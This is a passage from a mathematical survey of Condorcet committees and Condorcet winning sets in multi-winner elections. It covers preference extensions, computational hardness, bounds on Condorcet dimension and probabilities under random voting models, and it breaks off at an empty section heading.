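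Kaymak and Sanver (2003), in *Sets of alternatives as Condorcet winners*, reached a more favourable result by letting the extension vary. They require only that replacing a member with someone the voter ranks higher always improves a committee for her. Voters can use different extensions, and a voter can change hers between elections. They also require only that no rival beats the committee, which is the same as Fishburn's condition if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between committees.

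A committee X dominates a committee Y for a voter if she ranks X's best member at least as high as Y's best, X's second-best at least as high as Y's second-best, and so on down to the worst. She can then get from Y to X by a series of improvements, so she must prefer X whatever extension she uses. If neither committee dominates the other, she could prefer either.

Committee X can win under some extension exactly when no rival dominates it for a majority of voters. To prove this, Kaymak and Sanver construct an extension for X in which every voter ranks X as high as her ballot permits, below only the committees that dominate X for her. A rival can then beat X only if it dominates X for a majority.

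The ballots abcd, dabc and cabd pass this test. {c, d} dominates {a, b} for no voter, and {a, b} dominates {c, d} for the abcd voter, so {a, b} beats {c, d} if at least one of the other two voters prefers it. Kaymak and Sanver's theorem therefore allows {a, b} as a possible winner, while Kamwa and Merlin, who assume that everyone uses leximax, find that it loses.

Kamwa and Merlin object that the favourable result may need a different extension for each profile. A voter may have to care most about her favourite in one election and most about her least favourite in another, just because that helps the committee. Their objection seems right if the theorem is meant to show that Fishburn committees usually exist, but it doesn't affect the theorem's use as a test of what the ballots leave open. Assuming that every voter uses leximax also isn't obviously more realistic than letting voters differ.

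Some Gehrlein committees fail even the favourable test. Kamwa and Merlin give an example with seven voters, whose ballots are abcd, abdc, bacd, cadb, cbda, dacb and dbca. The Gehrlein committee for two seats is {a, b}, but {c, d} dominates it for each of the last four voters. For example, the cadb voter prefers c to a and d to b. So {c, d} beats {a, b} by 4 to 3 under every separable extension, and there is no Fishburn committee.

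Candidates a and b nevertheless each beat both c and d, also by 4 to 3. The first three voters support a and b in all four contests. The fourth vote comes from the dacb voter for a against c, the cadb voter for a against d, the dbca voter for b against c, and the cbda voter for b against d. Each of these four voters prefers a member to an outsider in only one of the four comparisons, so none of them prefers the committee.

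Kaymak and Sanver prove that a committee is unbeaten under every extension that meets their requirement exactly when it dominates each rival for a majority. This happens whenever more than half the voters put the committee's k members in their top k places, but it can also happen when no voter does. With the ballots acbd, adbc and bcda, for example, {a, b} wins under every separable extension. It dominates {c, d} for the acbd and adbc voters, and a and b each beat c and d in pairwise majority votes.

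Kaymak and Sanver's main theorems cover a broader problem, in which voters compare sets of different sizes. They prove that with at least three candidates, no set of two or more is guaranteed to win under every extension they allow. They also prove that at least one set always wins under some extension, but it may be the set of all candidates, which doesn't help fill a fixed number of seats. With two seats and the ballots abc, bca and cab, {a, b} beats {a, c}, {a, c} beats {b, c} and {b, c} beats {a, b} under every separable extension.

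### Voters who want a mixed committee

All these theorems assume that a voter wants the best candidates she can get. Kamwa and Merlin consider a department that hires two people from four applicants. One member of the hiring panel ranks them abcd for research and dcba for teaching. He may prefer {a, d}, the best researcher and the best teacher. If he ranked the applicants by research alone, d would be last on his ballot, and neither leximax nor leximin would put {a, d} first.

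Kamwa and Merlin turn this into an extension they call the preference for diversity. The voter most prefers the pair of her first and last choices, followed by first and third, first and second, second and last, second and third, and third and last. The rule is artificial, since a voter whose favourite is sure of a seat wants the other seat to go to the candidate she ranks lowest. But it is a simple way to see what happens without separability.

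A Fishburn committee can now exist where there is no Gehrlein committee. In one of Kamwa and Merlin's examples, the ballots are adbc, bacd and cdba. The adbc and cdba voters both like {a, c} best, because each ranks one of the two first and the other last, so {a, c} beats every rival committee. But the head-to-head majorities form a cycle in which b beats a, a beats c, c beats d and d beats b, so there is no Gehrlein committee.

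A Gehrlein committee and a Fishburn committee may both exist but share no members. With the ballots abdc, bdca, cbda, cdba and dabc, the Gehrlein committee is {b, d}, but the Fishburn committee is {a, c} because three of the five voters like it best. The same happens with the ballots abcd, dabc and cabd. Two of the three voters have c and d as their first and last choices, so {c, d} is the Fishburn committee, although c and d each lose to both a and b.

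Kamwa and Merlin conclude that we should expect no relationship between the two definitions unless voters' preferences over candidates are closely consistent with their preferences over committees. In the hiring example, the ballot is part of the problem, because a ranking by research alone leaves out half of what the panel member cares about.

### Electing each seat separately

Some elections fill named posts, with separate candidates for each. Suppose a and b stand for chair, and x and y for treasurer. One voter wants a and x. Another wants b and x and cares more about the chair, and a third wants a and y and cares more about the treasurer. Candidates a and x each win their own contest by 2 to 1. But the second and third voters both prefer b and y to a and x, because each gets the candidate she wants for the post she cares about more.

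Aslan, Dindar and Lainé study this problem in *When are committees of Condorcet winners Condorcet winning committees?* (2022). They consider extensions that depend only on the candidates' ranks, not their names, and assume that each post has a Condorcet winner. For two posts, they prove that if a Fishburn committee also exists, it is guaranteed to consist of these winners only when the voters' preferences are separable. This is again because a Fishburn committee has to beat every committee that differs from it in one post.

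Separability doesn't guarantee that a Fishburn committee exists. In the chair and treasurer example, all three voters have separable preferences, but every team loses to another. For two posts, the only way to guarantee that the separate winners form a Fishburn committee is for all voters to give priority to the same post. If everyone cares more about the chair, the team of a and x beats any team with a different chair, because a majority prefers a. It also beats any team with the same chair and a different treasurer, because a majority prefers x.

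This solution isn't available when the seats are all alike. Leximax voters also have priorities, but each starts with her own favourite, so they don't agree on what to compare first.

### How hard it is to check a committee

The direct way to test a proposed committee is to compare it with every rival. With 20 candidates and 10 seats there are 184,755 rivals, which is easy for a computer, but with 100 candidates and 10 seats there are about 17 trillion. Darmann (2013), in *How hard is it to tell which is a Condorcet committee?*, asks whether there is a shortcut. He assumes that voters give each candidate a score and prefer the committee with the higher total. A committee passes his strong test if it beats every rival, meaning that more voters prefer it than prefer the rival, and passes his weak test if no rival beats it.

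If each voter names just one candidate and prefers committees that include that candidate to those that don't, counting votes is enough to find a Condorcet committee. Between any two committees, the one whose members have more votes in total wins. The k candidates with the most votes therefore always pass the weak test, and they pass the strong test if no other k candidates have as many votes in total. If each voter instead names one candidate she opposes, the same method works with the k candidates who have the fewest votes against them.

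The problem becomes coNP-complete if voters each approve a fixed number of candidates that is at least two, if they each oppose such a fixed number, or if they rank all the candidates and the scores are Borda scores. This means that anyone who finds a winning rival can quickly prove that the committee fails, but there is probably no fast method that always finds such a rival when one exists.

Darmann proves this by turning a known hard puzzle into an election. The puzzle gives a list of pairs of items and asks whether we can choose at most k items so that every pair includes a chosen one. Take four items p, q, r and s, the pairs pq, qr and rs, and k = 2. Each item becomes a candidate and gets a stand-in, p′, q′, r′ or s′. Two more candidates, f and g, form the committee to be checked. Darmann's recipe then gives 41 voters:

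| Number of voters | Candidates they approve |
|---|---|
| 1 for each pair on the list (3 in all) | the two items in the pair |
| 6 for each item (24 in all) | the item and its stand-in |
| 14 | f and g |

The committee {q, r} beats {f, g} by 15 votes to 14. Its supporters are the 12 voters who approve q or r along with that item's stand-in, and all three voters for the pairs. The committee {p, s} misses the pair qr, so it gets only 14 votes and ties with {f, g}. A rival beats {f, g} only if its items solve the puzzle. Finding such a rival is easy here, but with hundreds of items it would mean solving a large version of the puzzle.

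Darmann also shows that it is hard to decide whether any committee of a given size passes, with either Borda or approval scores. For the strong test with approval scores, though, the only committee to check is the k candidates with the most approvals. If an outsider has at least as many approvals as a member, swapping the two produces a rival that the committee doesn't beat.

The candidates with the most approvals don't always form a Fishburn committee. Suppose three voters approve a and b, two approve only c, and two approve only d. Candidates a and b have three approvals each, and c and d have two. But {c, d} beats {a, b} by 4 to 3, because four different voters approve c or d, while the same three voters approve both a and b. There is no Fishburn committee here, since {c, d} loses to {a, c} by 3 to 2, and {a, c} and the other three committees each lose to {a, b} by 3 to 2.

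*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes a stricter version: for each rival committee, more than half of all voters must approve more members of the winning committee than of the rival. Voters who approve equally many members of both therefore count against the committee, whereas Darmann's version ignores them. The swap argument still applies, so under either version only the committee of the k candidates with the most approvals needs checking.

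For complete rankings and separable preferences, the Gehrlein committee has the same role. If one exists, the only comparisons left are with rivals that differ from it in at least two members.

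## Sets that no single outsider can beat

Whenever there are fewer seats than candidates, there may be no Gehrlein or Fishburn committee. The third definition is weaker, and some set of at most five candidates always satisfies it.

In *Condorcet Winning Sets*, Elkind, Lang and Saffidine start with a university department that needs a regular time for its research seminar. No slot suits everyone, but if each member can make at least one of two slots, the department can alternate between them. The same idea applies to ranked ballots. A set of candidates is a Condorcet winning set if, for each candidate outside it, more than half the voters rank at least one member of the set above that outsider. The member can differ from voter to voter.

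One can test a set by replacing its highest-ranked member on each ballot with a single name, S, and crossing out the other members. The set is a Condorcet winning set exactly when S is the Condorcet winner of the new profile. For example, if the ballots are abcd, cdab and dabc, testing {a, c} gives Sbd, Sdb and dSb. S beats b by 3 to 0 and d by 2 to 1, so {a, c} is a Condorcet winning set. Testing {a, b} gives Scd, cdS and dSc. Here d beats S by 2 to 1, so {a, b} is not a Condorcet winning set.

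Every Gehrlein committee is a Condorcet winning set. If member a beats outsider x, more than half the voters rank a above x, so fewer than half can rank x above every member. A Fishburn committee is also a Condorcet winning set when voters use leximax or leximin, because it is then a Gehrlein committee.

The converse fails when three voters have the cyclic rankings abc, bca and cab. Only the cab voter ranks c above both a and b, so {a, b} is a winning set, and so are the other two pairs. None of these pairs is a Gehrlein committee, because one member of each pair loses to the outsider.

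A winning set can leave out the Condorcet winner. With the ballots acb, acb, bca, bca and cab, candidate c beats both rivals by 3 to 2, b loses to both, and the Gehrlein committee for two seats is {a, c}. But {a, b} is also a winning set. Only the cab voter prefers c to both its members, while both bca voters prefer b to both members of {a, c}. The pair {a, b} would make a good shortlist, since it includes the first choice of four of the five voters. It would be an odd choice for two equal prizes, because c beats each winner head-to-head.

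The head-to-head totals don't determine which sets qualify. Elkind and colleagues compare an election with the ballots abcd, cdba and dabc to one with the ballots acdb, bcda and dabc. Each of the six head-to-head contests has the same winner and score in both elections. Yet {a, b} is a winning set only in the second, because in the first, two of the three voters (cdba and dabc) rank d above both a and b.

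### Why some small set always works

If we add a candidate to a winning set, it remains a winning set, since a voter who already had a member she preferred to an outsider still has one. An election therefore has winning sets of every size from the smallest one up. Gehrlein committees don't behave this way, since an election can have one for a single seat and none for two. Elkind and colleagues call the size of the smallest winning set the Condorcet dimension of the election. It is 1 if there is a Condorcet winner, and 2 for the three-candidate cycle.

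With few voters, a simple bound is enough. No outsider can beat a set containing the favourites of just over half the voters, because none of those voters prefers an outsider to their own favourite. Three candidates are therefore always enough for a panel of five judges.

With many voters, we can instead bound the dimension in terms of the number of candidates. If n is odd, every contest has a winner, so candidates beat half of their opponents on average, and at least one candidate beats half or more. We choose such a candidate, remove it and everyone it beats, and repeat with those who are left until nobody remains. Each outsider loses to a chosen candidate, so the chosen candidates form a winning set.

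With 1,000 candidates, at most 499 remain after the first choice, then 249, 124, 61, 30, 14, 6, 2 and 0, so nine members are enough. With m candidates, the method needs about log₂ m members, the number of times m can be halved before it reaches 1. If the number of voters n is even, we can set one voter aside, find a winning set for the others and add that voter's favourite.

The halving method produces a committee in which each outsider loses to some single member, which is more than the definition requires. Elkind and colleagues call such a committee a dominating set. No fixed size is enough to guarantee a dominating set in every election. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025) point out in *A Few Good Choices* that even if the member needs only 49% of the voters against each outsider, the better of two published bounds is still 3,927 members. A fixed bound of practical size has to use the fact that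 different voters can prefer different members to the same outsider.

Every election has a winning set of at most five candidates, although Elkind and colleagues believed that some elections would need arbitrarily large ones. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues (2024), in *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority*, trace the first fixed bound, 32, to work by Jiang, Munagala and Wang in 2020. The 2020 proof implies that some committee of k members always keeps the objectors for each outsider below a share 16/k of the voters, which is one half when k = 32. Charikar and colleagues reduced the bound to six, and Song and colleagues then reduced it to five.

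### The proof that five are enough

Song and colleagues derive their result from a market in which voters have random incomes and face personal prices for candidates. In *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*, Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026) remove the market and keep its main output, a lottery over the candidates. They draw a committee from the lottery and show that at least one possible draw is a winning set.

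The lottery gives each candidate a probability. For each voter, the candidates form a column of height 1, in which each candidate's block is as tall as its probability. The blocks follow the voter's ranking, with her favourite at the top. If she ranks the candidates abcd and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, then d's block runs from 0 to 0.4, c's from 0.4 to 0.5, b's from 0.5 to 0.8 and a's from 0.8 to 1. A candidate's rank for this voter is the height at which its block starts, which is the probability that a candidate drawn from the lottery is one she likes less. Here c has rank 0.4 and a has rank 0.8.

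For a height t between 0 and 1, a candidate is high for a voter if its rank is above t. The proof needs a lottery in which no candidate is high for more than a share 1 − t of the voters. Every lottery meets this bound on average, because the blocks that start above t all fit into the top 1 − t of a voter's column. A candidate drawn from the lottery is therefore high for her with probability at most 1 − t. But a particular candidate may still be high for more than a share 1 − t of the voters.

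The three-candidate cycle shows how this can happen. Let t be 0.6, so that no candidate may be high for more than 40% of the voters. A lottery that always picks a breaks this limit, because c has rank 1 for the two voters who prefer c to a, and so is high for two thirds of the electorate. Likewise, b is high for two thirds if the lottery always picks c, and a is high for two thirds if it always picks b. A lottery that gives each candidate probability 1/3 meets the limit. Each candidate then has rank 2/3 for the voter who puts it first and at most 1/3 for the others, so it is high for only a third of the voters.

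Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, guarantees a balanced lottery of this kind in every election. The balanced lottery picks only candidates that are high for the largest share of voters. The largest share is then no greater than the average, which is at most 1 − t. (The full proof takes extra care over candidates whose rank is exactly t.)

We now form a committee by drawing k candidates independently from this lottery. For each voter, a draw amounts to picking a random point in her column and taking the candidate whose block contains it. With probability 1 − t the point is above t, and then every candidate she prefers to the one drawn has a block that starts even higher, and is therefore high for her. A committee covers a voter if every candidate she ranks above all its members is high for her. A single point above t is enough to cover her,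 so the committee fails to do so with probability at most t^k. On average, then, a random committee leaves at most a share t^k of the voters uncovered, and at least one committee does as well as the average.

If a voter objects to that committee on behalf of an outsider x, either the voter is uncovered or x is high for that voter. At most a share t^k of the voters are uncovered, and x is high for at most a share 1 − t, so at most a share 1 − t + t^k object. Neither the lottery nor the committee depends on x, so the bound holds for every outsider.

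We choose t to minimize the bound. For k = 5, the best t is about 0.669, which gives 0.331 + 0.134 = 0.465, so fewer than half the voters object. For k = 4, the best t is about 0.630, which gives 0.370 + 0.157, or about 0.53, so the proof doesn't work for four members. This isn't evidence that some election needs five, because the sum counts any voter who is both kinds of objector twice.

*Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (Colinot and Newman, 2026) adapts an even shorter argument by Ramakrishnan. Suppose that no set of five is a winning set, so for every such set at least half the voters prefer some challenger to all five. A fixed-point argument then gives a lottery over candidates such that, if we draw five candidates from it and look up their challenger, the challenger has the same probabilities as a single draw. In each voter's ranking,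 with height measured by lottery probability, the challenger can be above all five only if it lies above height t, with probability at most 1 − t, or all five lie below t, with probability at most t⁵. With the best choice of t, these bounds add up to about 46.5%, so on average fewer than half the voters prefer the challenger to all five, which contradicts the assumption.

For large committees, it is better to draw only some of the members at first and then choose the rest to suit the voters who are still uncovered. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang sketch how this keeps the objectors below about 4.91/k of the voters, improving on bounds of 16/k from 2020 and 9.82/k from 2024.

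These proofs show that such a set exists but don't give a practical way to find it. Peters (2026) notes in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets* that every known construction of a fixed-size set depends on a result such as Kakutani's theorem. A computer can check every set of five, but with 100 candidates there are about 75 million.

### Elections that need three members

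Elkind and colleagues give an election with 15 voters and 15 candidates in which no pair is a winning set. The candidates form three groups of five, A, B and C. Five voters put the groups in the order ABC, five in the order BCA and five in the order CAB. The five voters who share a group order rank the members of each group 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123 and 51234, with one voter for each order.

If both members of a pair come from group A, the ten BCA and CAB voters rank everyone in C above them. If the pair is A2 and a member of B, ten voters rank group A above group B, and all but the two who start group A with A2 also rank A1 above A2. So eight of the 15 voters prefer A1 to both members of the pair. By symmetry, every other pair fails in one of these two ways. Three members are enough if there is one from each group, because only voters who put an outsider's group first can rank that outsider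 above all three, and at most four of them do.

The construction extends to any k, with k + 1 groups in a cycle and many candidates in each. A committee of k members leaves at least one group empty, meaning without a committee member. Some empty group must come just before a group X with at most one committee member, because if every empty group came just before a group with two or more, the committee would have at least k + 1 members. Voters who rank X first, or second behind that empty group, make up 2/(k + 1) of the electorate. If X has no committee member, all of these voters prefer any candidate in X to every member of the committee. If X has one, nearly all of them prefer the candidate just ahead of that member in the rotation to every member of the committee.

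The table compares this construction with the guarantees by the share of voters who object on behalf of the strongest outsider. In the construction, even the best committee can face a share as close as we like to the first figure. Each of the other two columns gives an upper limit that some committee always stays within.

| Members | Construction | Guarantee from Charikar and colleagues | Guarantee from Song and colleagues |
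|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.798 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.674 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.589 | 0.528 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.526 | 0.465 |
| 6 | 0.286 | 0.477 | 0.418 |

With three members, the construction approaches one half but never reaches it, so it just fails to produce an election that needs four. Charikar and colleagues conjecture that 2/(k + 1) is the true limit for every k, which would mean three members are always enough. They also give a reason to doubt this, since quite different constructions produce elections that need three members, and a more sophisticated one might produce an election that needs four.

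In 2014 Christian Geist used a program that solves logical puzzles to find the smallest election in which a set needs three members to be unbeaten by any single outsider. It has six voters and six candidates. Charikar and colleagues give a tidier version with the ballots adbcfe, becadf, cfabed, dcfabe, eadbcf and fbecad. The third, fourth and sixth voters prefer f to both a and b. For every other pair, there is also an outsider whom exactly three of the six voters prefer to both members.

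This example depends on how we treat ties. Some authors, including Colinot and Newman, reject a set only if more than half the voters object, and under that rule every pair in the example would pass. The two rules agree when the number of voters is odd. With an odd number of voters, an election that needs a set of three must have at least seven candidates, and Cervone, Hardin and Zwicker have found one with seven candidates and 21 voters.

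### Three, four or five?

No one has found an election that needs four members, and several natural ways of building one can't work. The 15-candidate example nests one cycle inside another. Nesting the result inside a third cycle doesn't help, because Elkind and colleagues prove that placing any election inside a cycle never pushes the dimension above three. They also consider the standard method for producing any desired majority graph, which adds two voters for each pair of candidates. Two members are always enough on those ballots.

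*MILP the Gap* (Zilberstein, Martins and Berker, 2026) describes an electorate by the share of voters who hold each of the m! rankings, so its result holds for any number of voters. It searches by computer for the electorate in which the best committee faces the largest share of objectors. The table gives that share, or a range where the computer ran out of time.

| Candidates | Two members | Three members |
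|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.467 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.524 | 0.353 to 0.400 |
| 8 | 0.532 to 0.600 | 0.375 to 0.444 |

Three members are therefore enough in every election with fewer than nine candidates. Much of this already followed from the halving method, which guarantees a winning set of three for up to 14 candidates if the number of voters is odd, and for up to six if it is even. The new cases are seven and eight candidates with an even number of voters. In the search, at most 44.4% of the voters object in the worst case with eight candidates, which is short of a majority. But this worst-case share grows with the number of candidates, so these results don't tell us much about elections with 50.

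To study larger elections, Zilberstein and colleagues let each candidate represent a type, a long cycle of nearly identical candidates. With three seats and up to six types, the worst share was exactly one half, the same as the limit of the earlier construction. Partial searches with seven to nine types found nothing worse. Zilberstein and colleagues also prove that the limit of 2/(k + 1) holds whenever k + 1 is at least eight ninths of m, but this covers only committees that include nearly all the candidates.

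Colinot and Newman turn the question into one about directed graphs, which are points joined by arrows. They consider graphs where we can draw a random set of points so that the arrows within it never form a cycle and every point has more than an even chance of being in the set. They prove that every election has a winning set of k members exactly when every such graph has k points such that no single point has arrows to all of them. To get from an election to a graph, they make a point for each candidate paired with each majority of voters. An arrow runs from one point to another if everyone in the first point's majority prefers the first point's candidate to the second's. The random set consists of the points whose majorities include a randomly chosen voter, and it has no cycles because all its arrows follow her ranking.

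Some kinds of election have tighter bounds. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) proves that four members are enough when voters and candidates are points on a plane and each voter prefers nearer candidates. Lassota, Vetta and von Stengel (2024) showed that three are enough if distance is measured along a street grid instead of in a straight line. *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (Kavitha, Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) proves that two are always enough when the candidates are ways of allocating objects, such as course places, to voters who each rank the objects. One interpretation is that doubling the number of places on every course allows an allocation that no allocation of the original places can beat.

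The exact bound in the general case is still unknown, according to Colinot and Newman in September 2026 and Zilberstein and colleagues in October. The research group Epoch AI's list of unsolved problems includes *Condorcet Winning Sets*, the problem of finding an election in which no three candidates form a winning set. Every search so far has failed, so three is the most likely answer, but a proof would need new ideas because the best current method can't rule out four or five.

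### Winning sets in random elections

Elections that need a set of three members are very rare under impartial culture (IC). Take two candidates a and b and an outsider c. Each voter is equally likely to rank these three in any of the six possible orders, and c comes first in two of them, so on average a third of the voters prefer c to both a and b. To defeat the pair, c needs half of the voters to do so, which is very unlikely when there are many voters.

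Elkind and colleagues prove that under IC, every pair of candidates is a winning set with probability at least 1 − m³e^(−n/24)/2. With ten candidates and 500 voters, the chance that any of the 45 pairs fails is less than one in two million. A single candidate has no comparable margin, because on average half the voters prefer any given rival, so a Condorcet winner can easily fail to exist even when a winning pair is almost certain.

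They also generated 666,000 random profiles with 15, 50 or 100 candidates and between 10 and 101 voters. All of them had dimension 1 or 2. With 101 voters, the dimension was 1 in 39.6% of profiles with 15 candidates but 9.3% of those with 100. Dominating sets sometimes had to be larger. With 50 candidates and 100 voters, 13.2% of profiles had no dominating set smaller than three.

Almost every pair qualifies under IC, so the definition does little to help choose a committee. Even a pair that includes the Condorcet loser usually passes. Elkind and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test: for each outsider, more than two thirds of the voters must prefer at least one member of the pair to that outsider. With 20 candidates, usually only a few of the 190 pairs passed, and often just one, but in some profiles none did.

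These results assume many more voters than candidates. *Winning in the Limit* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the number of voters is large but fixed and the number of candidates grows without limit. The best committee of k then faces objections from about 1/k of the voters, compared with 1/(k + 1) when voters far outnumber candidates. The intended uses include recommender systems, where a few users or criteria rank many items.

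In a committee of k, there must be a member whom at least n/k of the n voters like best among the committee. With enough candidates, there is almost certainly an outsider whom all but one of these voters prefer to that member, and hence to the whole committee. So about n/k voters object whichever committee we choose. Lin and colleagues prove that picking strong candidates for k different groups of voters keeps the number of objectors to about n/k at most.

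Three members are therefore almost certain to form a winning set in these elections too, with about a third of the voters objecting. For two members the share is about one half, which is exactly the threshold, so the theorem doesn't settle that case. Two members almost always suffice under IC with many voters, but this result doesn't automatically extend to elections with very many candidates.

### When a majority is too weak a test

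Being a winning set is a weak requirement for a council with many seats. Every election has a winning set of five members, and adding any other candidates to it gives a larger winning set. Song and colleagues also question whether a voter should accept a committee of 20 just because she prefers one member to the outsider. They propose that she should object unless she ranks at least t members above the outsider, so t = 1 gives the ordinary winning set.

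A larger committee is needed when, for each outsider, a majority of voters must prefer at least t members to that outsider, rather than just one. For t = 2, 19 members are always enough, and some elections need at least five. For large t, the necessary size approaches 2t, so a majority of voters can prefer roughly half the members of a large committee to any given outsider.

Local stability also compares each outsider with a voter's favourite committee member, but it takes fewer objectors to defeat the committee. Aziz and colleagues, who introduced the term, call a committee of k locally stable if no outsider is ranked above all its members by more than n/(k + 1) of the n voters. That means a majority for one seat and more than a tenth of the voters for nine. The principle is that a group large enough to deserve a seat shouldn't all prefer the same outsider to every committee member. Some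 authors use a quota of n/k instead.

Calver and colleagues give an example with six candidates on a left–right line in which each voter votes for two. The winners are A and B, at the left end. The five voters furthest to the right prefer each of the four losers to both winners, and five is enough to make the committee unstable.

If each voter judges a committee by her favourite member, it is enough to check single outsiders, even when groups of voters can ask for several seats at once. Suppose that a share 3/k of the voters prefer some set of three candidates to the committee. At least a third of them have the same favourite among the three, so a share of at least 1/k prefer that one candidate to every committee member. Charikar and colleagues use this argument to connect winning sets with earlier research on stable committees.

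With the lower quota, a locally stable committee may not exist, whatever the number of seats. In elections built from k + 1 groups, every committee has an outsider whom nearly 2/(k + 1) of the voters prefer to all its members, and that is about twice the share that local stability allows. The six-voter election above is an example for two seats. The quota there is n/(k + 1) = 2, and for every pair, three voters object in favor of the same outsider. The best general guarantee comes from the proof for five, which shows that there is always a committee to which fewer than 4.91/k of the voters object.

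Under IC with many voters, an outsider's expected number of objectors against any given committee is n/(k + 1), which equals the quota. Random variation in the votes therefore determines whether a particular outsider exceeds the quota, just as it determines whether one candidate beats another head-to-head.

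## How often a committee exists in randomly generated ballots

If many voters rank the candidates at random, almost any two candidates form a Condorcet winning set, but a Gehrlein committee of two often doesn't exist. How often a Gehrlein committee exists depends on the number of candidates m, the number of seats k and the random model. The probabilities below are for Gehrlein committees. They are also upper limits on the probability that a Fishburn committee exists if all voters use leximax or leximin.

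### A fair coin for each pair

The simplest model leaves the voters out. A fair coin decides each contest between two candidates, and no toss affects another. To be a Gehrlein committee, a given set of k candidates must win all k(m − k) of its contests against outsiders, which happens with probability 1/2^(k(m − k)). If C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m candidates, a Gehrlein committee of size k exists with probability

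C(m, k) / 2^(k(m − k)).

With four candidates and two seats, there are six possible pairs and each would have to win four contests, so the probability that a Condorcet committee exists is 6/16, or 37.5%. With six candidates and three seats, there are 20 possible trios and each would have to win nine contests, so the probability is 20/512, or 3.9%. With nine candidates and four seats, it is 126/2^20, or about one in 8,300.

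The formula adds up the probabilities for the separate sets. This sum is exact because two Gehrlein committees of the same size can't exist at once, as Bubboloni, Diss and Gori (2018) also observe in *Extensions of the Simpson voting rule to the committee selection setting*. If they could, the sum would count some outcomes twice and be too large. For example, two dice each show a six with probability 1/6, but the probability of at least one six is 11/36, not 12/36, because both dice can show a six.

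For four candidates, we can check the formula by listing outcomes. Six tosses have 64 possible outcomes, and 24 of these put the candidates in a full order, one for each ranking. A committee of two exists exactly when there is a full order, so its probability is 24/64, or 37.5%, which matches the formula. With more candidates, a full order is less likely than a committee of one particular size. For six candidates, the probability of a full order is 720/2^15, or 2.2%, compared with 3.9% for a committee of three.

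### Why rankings do better than coins

Under impartial culture (IC), the two candidates in any one contest are still equally likely to win, since each voter is equally likely to rank either above the other. But the contests are not independent, because each voter's choices in all of them come from a single ranking.

If a beats b, a is more likely to beat c too, because the two contests are correlated. A voter who ranks the three candidates abc or acb supports a in both contests, one who ranks them bca or cba opposes a in both, and one who ranks them bac or cab supports a in only one. If each contest is scored +1 when the voter supports a and −1 otherwise, the product of the two scores is +1 for four of the six equally likely rankings and −1 for the other two. The average product, 2/6 = 1/3, is the correlation between the two contests, and the margins of victory in the whole electorate have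 the same correlation. Two contests with no candidate in common, such as a against b and c against d, have correlation zero.

In a large electorate, these correlations determine the probability of a Condorcet winner. By the central limit theorem, candidate a's margins over b and c behave like measurements of a random point on a plane, taken along two directions from the centre. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction. The correlation between the margins equals the cosine of the angle between the two measuring directions, so a correlation of 1/3 gives an angle of 70.5°. Both margins are positive when the point lies within 90° of both directions, which leaves an arc of 180° − 70.5° = 109.5°. Candidate a therefore beats both rivals with probability 109.5/360, or 30.4%. The same is true of b and c, and only one candidate can beat both others, so a Condorcet winner exists with probability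 3 × 30.4% = 91.2%. If the pairwise contests were independent coin flips, the measuring directions would be at right angles, the arc would be 90° and the probability would be 75%.

With four candidates, a Condorcet winner must have three positive margins, so the random point lies in three-dimensional space. The directions in which all three margins are positive form a triangle on a sphere, with three angles of 109.5°. The triangle covers a share of the sphere equal to the sum of its angles minus 180°, divided by 720°, which is 20.6%. Any of the four candidates could be the winner, so the probability that one exists is 82.5%, compared with 50% if a fair coin decided each pairwise contest.

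### Strength and luck

Angles are harder to use for a committee of two or more, but we can picture the same correlations another way. Suppose each candidate has a random strength drawn from a bell curve, and each pair of candidates has a separate amount of luck, drawn from the same curve, that may favour either of them. Candidate a beats b if a's strength plus the luck in their contest is greater than b's strength.

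The margin in each contest then has three equal sources of variation: the strengths of the two candidates and the luck in that contest. Two contests that share a candidate share one of these sources, so their margins have a correlation of 1/3 if the shared candidate needs to win both or lose both, and −1/3 otherwise. Margins of contests with no shared candidate are uncorrelated. Margins under IC have exactly the same correlations, and for a large electorate the probabilities depend only on these, so the model gives the right probabilities for committees of any size.

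In the coin model, all candidates are equally strong and chance decides every contest. Under IC, no candidate has an advantage before the ballots are drawn, but the ballots still make some candidates stronger than others, and a trio of strong candidates is likely to win many of its contests together. With six candidates, a given trio wins all nine contests against the other three with probability 1/512 in the coin model but about 1/47 under IC.

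Once we fix the strengths, the contests are independent, so the probability that a given set wins all its contests is the product of the probabilities of winning each one. Averaging this product over the possible strengths gives the probability for one set. Multiplying by C(m, k), the number of sets, gives the total, because at most one set of size k can win all its contests. Numerical integration gives 73.9% for two seats with four candidates, about 59% with five and about 48% with six. For three seats and six candidates, it gives a little over 42%. For a single seat, the figures are 74.9% with five candidates and 68.5% with six.

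### Reversing every ballot

If every voter reverses her ballot, every contest has the opposite result. When k candidates beat all the others before the reversal, the other m − k beat them afterward and so form a Gehrlein committee. Reversing the ballots again restores the original committee, so elections with a committee of size k correspond one to one with elections with a committee of size m − k.

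Under IC, a ballot and its reverse are equally likely, so a profile and its reverse are too. The same holds under impartial anonymous culture (IAC), because reversal only moves the counts from one ranking to another. Under both models, a Condorcet committee of size k is therefore as likely to exist as one of size m − k. With three candidates, the probability under IC is 91.2% for a committee of two, the same as for a committee of one. With six candidates, the probability is the same for four seats as for two.

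Reversing every ballot turns a Condorcet winner into a Condorcet loser. *Computations of volumes and Ehrhart series in four candidates elections* (Bruns, Ichim and Söger, 2017) uses this fact to shorten its calculations. Bubboloni and colleagues prove more generally that a set's weakest result against an outsider stays the same if we reverse the ballots and replace the set with the candidates outside it.

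The symmetry is also useful for checking simulations. Diss, Kamwa and Tlidi (2019), in *On some k-scoring rules for committee elections*, report that Gehrlein found similar relationships under IC in 1985 for how often voting rules elect the committee. In their own simulations under IAC, two percentages that should have been equal differed by 1.4 points. They attribute the gap to approximation, but it is larger than chance alone would produce with a million simulated elections per case.

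### Exact values under IAC

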